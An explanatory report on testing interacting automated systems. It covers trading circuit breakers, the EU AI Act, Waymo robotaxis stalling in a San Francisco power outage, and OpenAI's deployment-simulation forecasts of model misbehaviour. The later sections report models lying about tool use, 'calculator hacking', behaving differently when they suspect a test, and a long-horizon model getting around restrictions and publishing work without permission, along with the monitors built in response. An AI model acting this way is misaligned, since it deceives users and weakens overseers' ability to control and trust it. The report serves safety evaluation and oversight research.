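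The pause did not cover individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too sharply, which was sensible for each firm on its own. When many stopped at about the same time, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level a few minutes earlier, some for a cent or less. Testing each firm's off switch separately would have confirmed that it worked, but would not have revealed the effect of many firms stopping at once.

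CME Group (2010) responded to the regulators' report by urging them to require consistent price limits and similar pauses across share and futures markets. The Commission's rules now require every EU venue with algorithmic trading to be able to halt or restrict it automatically. Venues must also reject orders with extreme prices or sizes, and be able to cancel a firm's waiting orders if the market contains erroneous duplicate orders.

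### AI and current supervision

Neither EU regulation mentions AI, and regulators have so far applied the existing rules to it. ESMA (2026) published its briefing on 26 February as non-binding guidance for national regulators. The briefing draws on a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls, which block or flag suspect orders before they reach a venue. ESMA began that review after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA found their methods varied and were not always robust.

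ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain or modify a machine learning component, change a data source, or start using the algorithm in a new market. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm increases an algorithm's typical order size by 2 per cent ten times, the orders end up 22 per cent larger, even though each increase might seem too small to require a new test.

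A firm that buys an algorithm from a vendor remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the firm to have access to the test records and to be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent.

Firms should also consider AI in their annual self-assessments and be able to explain how it affects an algorithm's decisions, according to *MiFID II*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the briefing. This may be difficult, since *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that many AI tools may not be explainable.

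### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems according to their use. It places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Both law firms note that trading is not on the high-risk list. CMS adds that the list is reviewed annually, so this could change.

For a high-risk system, Annex IV of the Act requires the supplier to prepare technical documentation that describes, where applicable, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. Before putting the system on the market, the supplier must also complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, suppliers carry out this assessment themselves.

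At that stage, the supplier of a widely sold product may not know who its customers will be. A company selling a credit-scoring system can document the data formats and connections it supports, but not how the system will interact with the fraud detection software of a bank the company has not yet dealt with. The Act has no equivalent of the conformance test, which a trading firm must pass separately for each venue it joins.

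The Act relies partly on monitoring after sale to fill this gap. Suppliers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and inform the supplier of risks and serious incidents. This monitoring could reveal interaction effects that no supplier could have found in advance, but only after they had occurred in live use. The supplier would also depend on its customers for much of the evidence, since the interactions take place on the customers' systems.

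The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

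## Driverless cars in a city power cut

San Francisco cannot turn away driverless taxis the way an exchange can turn away a trading firm that has not tested its software, because California's state agencies issue the permits. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the taxi service, so it is the supplier here and the city is the host. Waymo's cars rely on the city's traffic signals, which run on electricity from PG&E.

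On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers* (2025) puts the start at about 1:09 p.m. The outage peaked at around 4 p.m., when PG&E shut down equipment so that firefighters could work safely, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*. KQED reported that just over 40,000 customers still had no electricity at 9:30 p.m.

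Traffic signals went dark, and by evening Waymo cars were stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five were crowding the junction outside his apartment.

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

The following week, Waymo said in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It was slower to say how many cars had stopped. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, asked for the number at a hearing in January. Waymo's lawyer replied that even the raw figure was a trade secret, according to the CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026).

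Three weeks later, however, Waymo (2026) said in a filing that 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other 60 or so, someone had to retrieve the car.

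The number of individual cars that stopped is not public, but it cannot be more than 829. The county transport authority, SFCTA, is therefore mistaken in saying that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Some cars must have stopped more than once. Not every stop happened at a dark signal, since the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers.

Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, but the city's records include some long ones. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a public transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher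 spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later and resumed it in most areas the next day. But the city received the most reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. These reports probably understate the problem, because staff put emergencies ahead of record-keeping. The city documented at least four cars that first responders had moved, while Waymo knew of two.

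### From one request to a queue

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The car halts, gives way to vehicles that arrived before it, and then crosses. Sometimes its software first sends a request for a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly, so a single request does little harm.

For the first few hours of the outage, the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals. At about 5 p.m. their requests to remote assistants rose well above the usual level, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo has not fully explained the timing. The outage had recently peaked and the sun set just before five, so either could have contributed.

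This example uses invented numbers to show how such a queue grows. Suppose 600 cars are driving in a blacked-out district, and each reaches a dark signal every five minutes, making 120 crossings a minute. If one crossing in four triggers a request, 30 requests arrive each minute, but the remote assistants can answer only 20. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer.

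With 300 cars, 15 requests would arrive each minute and the assistants would keep up. With 900 cars, 45 requests would arrive each minute, and after ten minutes 250 cars would be waiting, two and a half times as many as with 600 cars.

This calculation somewhat overstates the queue, because a waiting car cannot reach another signal and send another request. With that correction, about 80 of the 600 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. The queue would level off at 200 cars, because the 400 still moving would send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants could answer. A third of the fleet would then be stopped at junctions, with other traffic stuck behind it.

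Waymo told San Francisco supervisors at a hearing in March that the surge in requests there also slowed answers on the first responder hotline. Dispatchers therefore struggled to report blocked roads when there were the most to report.

Poor mobile coverage may have made the delays worse. Two days after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Lightsource said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In its January filing, the company attributed the slow responses only to the volume of requests. If connections were also failing, adding remote assistants would have helped less than the arithmetic suggests.

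### Why testing each car would miss the queue

Suppose an engineer switches off one traffic signal and sends a single car through the junction. The car either crosses unaided or sends a request to assistants, who answer quickly because they have little else to do. The engineer could repeat the test at every signal in the city, one at a time, and every test would pass. A queue forms only when many cars send requests within the same few minutes, so the engineer could run 7,000 of these tests without seeing one.

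Records of normal service would be misleading too. Suppose each of the 600 cars needs help once an hour, independently of the others, for reasons such as a badly parked van or a confusing road sign. The assistants would receive ten requests a minute on average. Only about two minutes a day would bring more than 20 requests, and the assistants would soon clear the excess. A manager with months of these records could reasonably conclude that capacity for 20 a minute was generous. In a power cut the requests are no longer independent, because one event causes all the cars to request help at once.

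This type of interaction effect arises when many copies of one system respond to the same outside event. Each response is acceptable alone, but together they overwhelm something the copies share, in this case the remote assistants and the road. Many firms' trading systems likewise stopped at about the same time during the 2010 market crash, but those systems had different owners. AI agents that make correlated decisions may also have different owners. Waymo was better placed to anticipate the problem than any of those firms because it had designed every car's response and ran the remote assistance itself. It could therefore estimate the queue without needing another organisation's confidential information.

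Human drivers met the same dark signals, but each car had a driver who could decide when to cross, so the capacity to make decisions grew with the number of cars. Tesla told the CPUC that its passenger cars in California, which have a driver at the wheel, kept running without interruption.

A more useful test would simulate the whole fleet in a blacked-out district, with a realistic number of remote assistants, and enlarge the district until requests to the assistants began to queue. The EU's yearly stress test for trading firms is similar, but goes only up to twice the recent peak. Waymo has not published how much requests rose, so it is unclear whether testing at twice the peak would have been enough.

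### What Waymo knew beforehand

By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, at the March hearing, the company said its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury in San Francisco than human drivers. Such figures are good evidence of how individual cars drive, but they provide almost no information about what happens when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

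Waymo had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and said they had worked well in smaller power cuts. In the invented example, halving the number of cars removed the queue, so success in smaller power cuts was weak evidence about a large one. A pilot on the day of the large power cut would also have looked successful if it had ended at 4 p.m.

Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 2,500 vehicles across several US cities, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo said at the March hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars in operation.

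There had also been warnings about stopped cars. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, city officials documented dozens of driverless cars obstructing traffic in the months before the CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. In June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

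### The argument over foreseeability

Waymo argues that its cars mostly behaved as designed. It said they handled the great majority of dark signals, and that those that waited did so to avoid entering a junction at the wrong moment. It called the outage a "novel challenge" and pointed out that the city had advised residents to stay at home. It told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking to address. At the March hearing, however, Waymo apologised for poor communication and called its delay in contacting the city unacceptable.

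Its critics largely accept that the driving software worked. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an "operational management failure" in handling so many cars at once. He argued that regulators should make the companies prove they can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could have enough remote staff for a disaster.

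The critics have the stronger argument about whether the problem was foreseeable. A widespread power cut is an ordinary planning assumption in a city prone to earthquakes, even though nobody could have predicted the date of the fire. Estimating the queue required only rough figures for how many cars would be affected, how often they would send requests and how fast the assistants could answer. Waymo's argument about the congestion is stronger. With so many signals out, traffic would have jammed anyway, and SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage.

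### Changes after the outage

Waymo can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, so they send fewer requests. In the invented example, if one crossing in eight triggered a request instead of one in four, only 15 requests would arrive each minute and no lasting queue would form. However, each car makes more crossings without a human check. Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so staff can act before the queue grows long.

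California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the vehicles, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and provide a manual override. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* explains that driverless cars must leave an emergency zone within two minutes of officials electronically closing it off. The department first published a draft in April 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, so the power cut did not prompt the rules. They should help to clear stopped cars, but answering first responders faster does not prevent a queue of confirmation requests.

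San Francisco also asked the CPUC to have companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Those exercises would be a form of joint evaluation. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision by the commissioner in charge, covers administrative matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, but not emergency planning.

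Three days after the DMV's emergency provisions took effect, Waymo cars added to gridlock around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Lurie wrote to the state that manual overrides had reportedly not worked as designed, and asked for proof that driverless fleets could handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to cars entering construction zones.

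The same month, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Less than a week later, the company announced another pause, this time before a storm forecast for Thanksgiving (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Taking the fleet off the road in advance avoids having to predict how hundreds of cars will behave together, but the company cannot do this for a substation fire because it gets no forecast of one.

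## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

A company that replaces one chatbot model with another can have the new model answer messages that users sent to the old one, so it has more evidence than Waymo, which had little record of how its cars behave in a large power cut. OpenAI published a method of this kind in June 2026 and named it deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on the GPT-5 series, a family of models that ChatGPT has offered since August 2025.

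Developers usually test a model's safety with prompts written or selected because they are likely to produce bad replies. These prompts can show that such replies are possible, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will receive them. Deployment simulation is meant to estimate that rate.

### How the replay works

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off just after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Suppose a user asked for a summary of an article, received one, and then asked the chatbot to check a figure online. The researchers keep everything up to and including the request to check the figure, delete the old model's answer to it and have the new model write its own.

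In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. In the fourth, a separate AI model grades each reply for every type on the list, and the share it flags for each type becomes the forecast. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000 for lying about a tool's output, the researchers expect that rate in live use. In the fifth step, after release, they run the same grader with the same instructions on live conversations and compare the two rates.

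The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the user never reads it, so the replay cannot show how people would respond to the new model. A silent run of a sepsis model has the same limit. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

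### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The researchers tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or the handling of vulnerable users, and the other nine mostly involved dishonesty or poor work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. This was after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the revised forecasts could not have drawn on them.

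Williams and colleagues measured accuracy by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. The median error across the three releases was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

That is close enough to be useful for many decisions, but the same grader produced both rates. If it missed half of all lies, both rates would be half the true figure and the forecast would still look accurate. To detect some kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model that conceals its intentions there could look honest both before and after release.

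### Did the replay beat simpler forecasts?

The researchers compared the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of past user messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They asked which method better predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of 13 (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts for 7 of 13 (54 per cent).

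Those 13 cases come from all three releases, so only four of them tested the blind forecasts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because the prompts drew no measurable extremist content from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

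A tougher competitor was the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The replay came closer for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study gave no support to the researchers' main hypothesis that the replay would beat this forecast. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which for a forecast rate p and K bad replies out of N is:

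−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and a forecast gets a high score if it gave the observed count a very low probability. Errors on common types of misbehaviour tend to affect the score most, because K is larger for those types. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 types.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
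|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that lies about tools would roughly triple, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed. On made-up facts, the old rate was a much better forecast, and the replay's disadvantage was about as large as its advantage on lies about tools. Of the 20 types, 11 changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between the two models, and the replay came closer than the forecast of no change on eight of these. It came closer on only three of the other nine.

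The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was about 35, or 21 times as high. Using the old rate would have given an error of only about a factor of three.

Yet the audit in step three did detect calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it by auditing a simulation of that release, so OpenAI could have known about it before users did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one fairly common behaviour.

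### Environment error and conversation error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from live use, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running a second replay after GPT-5.4's release, in which the model answered messages from its own live conversations. The model and the mix of messages were the same as in live use, so any difference between the replayed and live replies had to come from the environment. The difference between the first and second replays then gave the error due to the change in messages.

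Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in live use, 10 times when the new model replays its own conversations, and 8 times when it replays the old model's. The environment error is 30/10 = 3, the conversation error is 10/8 = 1.25, and the total error is 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. The two errors can also partly cancel. If replaying the old model's conversations gave 20 instead of 8, the conversation error would be 10/20 = 0.5 and the total error only 1.5, although the environment would be as unrealistic as before.

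For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers had tested the right situations in an environment that did not match the real one.

The researchers suspect the error arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves live users, a fault they have since corrected. Tools are another likely source of error, because a web search repeated months later returns different pages. Calculator hacking involves using a tool, so it may have been especially sensitive to such differences.

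Environment fidelity is therefore worth checking before release. A supplier can replay the current model on its own recent conversations and check whether this reproduces the known live rates. If it does not, the forecast for the new model is suspect too.

The conversation error was smaller, but it depends on which period the researchers sample from. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the live rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The researchers had sampled from a long period for breadth, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

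### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness could make any safety test misleading, because a model that behaves better when it detects a possible test will look safer than it is. Tests that replay past conversations should be harder to detect than artificial ones because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Live use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
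|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests ranged from school mathematics problems to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. In the second row, the zeros are for tests of ability, and the figures for tests of alignment (which check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) run from 1.2 to 26.8 per cent. The copy that labelled the transcripts seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the live conversations it wrongly labelled as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with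 schoolwork.

Models released since then more often suspect that they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The reassuring figures for GPT-5.2 may not apply to these models.

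Even if a model often suspects that it is being tested, its test results may still predict its live behaviour, provided it is equally suspicious in live use. Forecasts become less accurate when suspicion is more common in the test and also changes what the model does. The effect on behaviour is harder to measure than the difference in frequency. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

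### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

An agent's task is harder to replay than a chatbot's conversation. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, in which the agent reads files, edits them, runs programs and contacts other services. The result of each call depends on the state of those files, programs and services when the agent makes it. By the time of the replay, colleagues may have rewritten the files, and a service that was down may be working again.

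A faithful test would give the agent the same live systems it will use after release. But an unreleased model with that access could delete or leak data, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent. Tests can also reach live systems by accident, as happened with some Claude models. A test with no access is safe, but the agent soon requests something the test cannot supply.

Williams and colleagues' answer was to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. To improve its guesses, the researchers gave the simulator four aids:

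- the record of the original task, so that an identical command can get an identical result, including any error that occurred at the time
- a copy of the code as it stood then, in an isolated container where the simulator can actually run commands
- a searchable database of commands and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task in the realism test, another model was given the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of cases without the aids and 49.5 per cent with all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

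The result is impressive, but it shows only that this particular judge could not tell the difference. A plausible response can still be wrong. For example, the hospital purchasing agent resends an order when the reply is slow. A simulator trained on the records of clerks who pressed the button once might treat the second request as a harmless repeat and report a single order. The judge would see nothing odd and would miss the double order.

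A better check is to compare the simulation's rates of misbehaviour with known rates. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks with simulated tools, the rates were similar to those in the real tasks, roughly within the margin of error. The company then used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, and expected it to misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

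In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also used test environments that resemble live use. They had models act as a research assistant at an AI laboratory to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell the simulated coding tasks from real ones.

OpenAI has continued to simulate Codex tasks for newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, has a section on such forecasts. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

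### What the forecast means for a host

The ChatGPT study left out some of the conversations that would matter most to a host. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, which organisations buy for their staff, and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It also excluded Codex, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, and users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models.

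A hospital that builds a purchasing agent on GPT-5.4 would probably connect through the API, with its own instructions and tools. The study's forecasts average over a different mix of situations from the hospital's. They are also based on ChatGPT's instructions and tools, so the hospital's agent might behave differently even for the same request. A rate of 10 lies per 100,000 ChatGPT replies could be far too high or too low as an estimate for the hospital's agent, and nothing in the study indicates which. The Codex simulation is closer to what the hospital needs, but it drew on tasks from OpenAI's own staff.

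The method would be more useful to a host than the published figures are. An organisation that already uses an agent could replay its own past tasks with the new model before switching, much as a hospital can validate a sepsis model on its own records. The organisation would need legal permission to reuse its task records, a good grader, and a simulator for its tools. It would often have to grade without seeing the model's full reasoning, which developers generally do not share. A host connecting its first agent would be less able to use the method, because its records would show only how people did the work.

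### A test with public conversations

An outsider without access to private conversations can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and volunteers who received free access to them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the results with live rates in ChatGPT.

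Forecasts based on WildChat conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more in live use. That is only slightly better than chance, but still better than one might expect from conversations that are two or three years old and mostly very short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports a companion analysis that added two other models, in which 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate.

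The forecasts were much less reliable for misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Errors for six such types were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, and two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user. Public chat records are therefore least useful for forecasting the behaviour that matters most to a host planning to connect an agent.

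Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader reduced accuracy less. The average error across the types of misalignment rose from 3.6 to 4.0, though the grader became much worse at detecting when a model had concealed its uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll also had an OpenAI model judge replies by 15 models from four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Its ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios. The agreement may mean that ordinary conversations provide some evidence about serious risks, or only that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

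### Failures too rare to appear in the test

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, so after a test with no failures, 3/N is an approximate upper bound on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. After 100,000 replies without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If the hospital's purchasing agent had placed 10,000 test orders without an error, it could still get up to 15 orders a day wrong at a host that handles 50,000 orders a day.

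The bound holds only if the trials resemble live use, do not depend on one another, and are graded by a grader that catches every failure. If the grader catches half, the bound doubles. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed failures when they looked for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only after ten occurrences, and that up to ten new types might exist. This gave a bound of about 2.9 per 100,000, compared with 0.4 per 100,000 under the simple rule.

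Large suppliers need to know about much rarer events. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but would happen 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and also recommends tests that deliberately provoke the worst failures.

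*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led study, extended the forecast to rarer failures. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produces a safe reply once might produce a harmful one if someone repeated it a thousand times. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful reply the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They estimate p for every prompt in a small test, either by generating many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. They then use the highest values of p in that test to forecast the highest values in a larger set of prompts.

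For this they convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a regular pattern, and here the researchers expected the scores to fall on a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

In this formula, ψ(n) is the score that only one prompt in n reaches. The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They can then choose a much larger n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

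Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 per cent. For the line through those two points, a is about −8 and b is about −22.4. The line implies that one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about 0.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 at least about 2 per cent. A developer could make this forecast from a test of 1,000 prompts in which no harmful reply appeared.

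Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. The prompts asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The average error in those settings was roughly fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off, although mostly where the forecast and true probabilities were both tiny. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler statistical method forecast too low 72 per cent of the time.

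A small risk per prompt can also become a large risk across many prompts. If 10,000 users each send a prompt with a 0.01 per cent chance of a harmful reply, the chance that at least one user receives a harmful reply is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent.

The method assumes that the prompts in live use come from the same mix as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries that deployed models receive each day. The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from. The hospital agent's double order could not happen in either organisation's tests, so its probability there was zero and extrapolating from the other results would not have predicted it.

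### Limited use of a long-running model

Past conversations also become a worse guide when a new model can do things that its predecessors could not. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after such a jump. OpenAI saw such a jump in 2026 with a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI's staff began to use the model.

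OpenAI staged the connection by first giving the model to a limited number of internal users and monitoring its work. The model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and reported back, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. A series of steps could lead to something its users would never have approved, even when each step looked acceptable. OpenAI's account does not mention deployment simulation, so the episode is not evidence for or against that method.

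The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them. Its earlier safeguards had mostly judged one action at a time, so it added a monitor that reviews a task as a whole and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI then recreated a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards to see whether they would stop these known failures. Deployment simulation, by contrast, samples ordinary conversations to estimate a rate. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because the recreated environments were imperfect.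 The result is also weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these ones.

On this basis the company restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause.

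A pause does not always undo what the model has already done. In one of the incidents, the model made some of its work public without permission. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but people outside the company had already seen and used it. A host planning a staged connection should therefore ask which actions it could reverse, as well as how fast it could cut off access. OpenAI was both supplier and host, so it could make every decision itself. Two separate organisations would need to agree in advance who may stop the agent and who may read the records of its actions.

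## Claude models that reached real systems during tests

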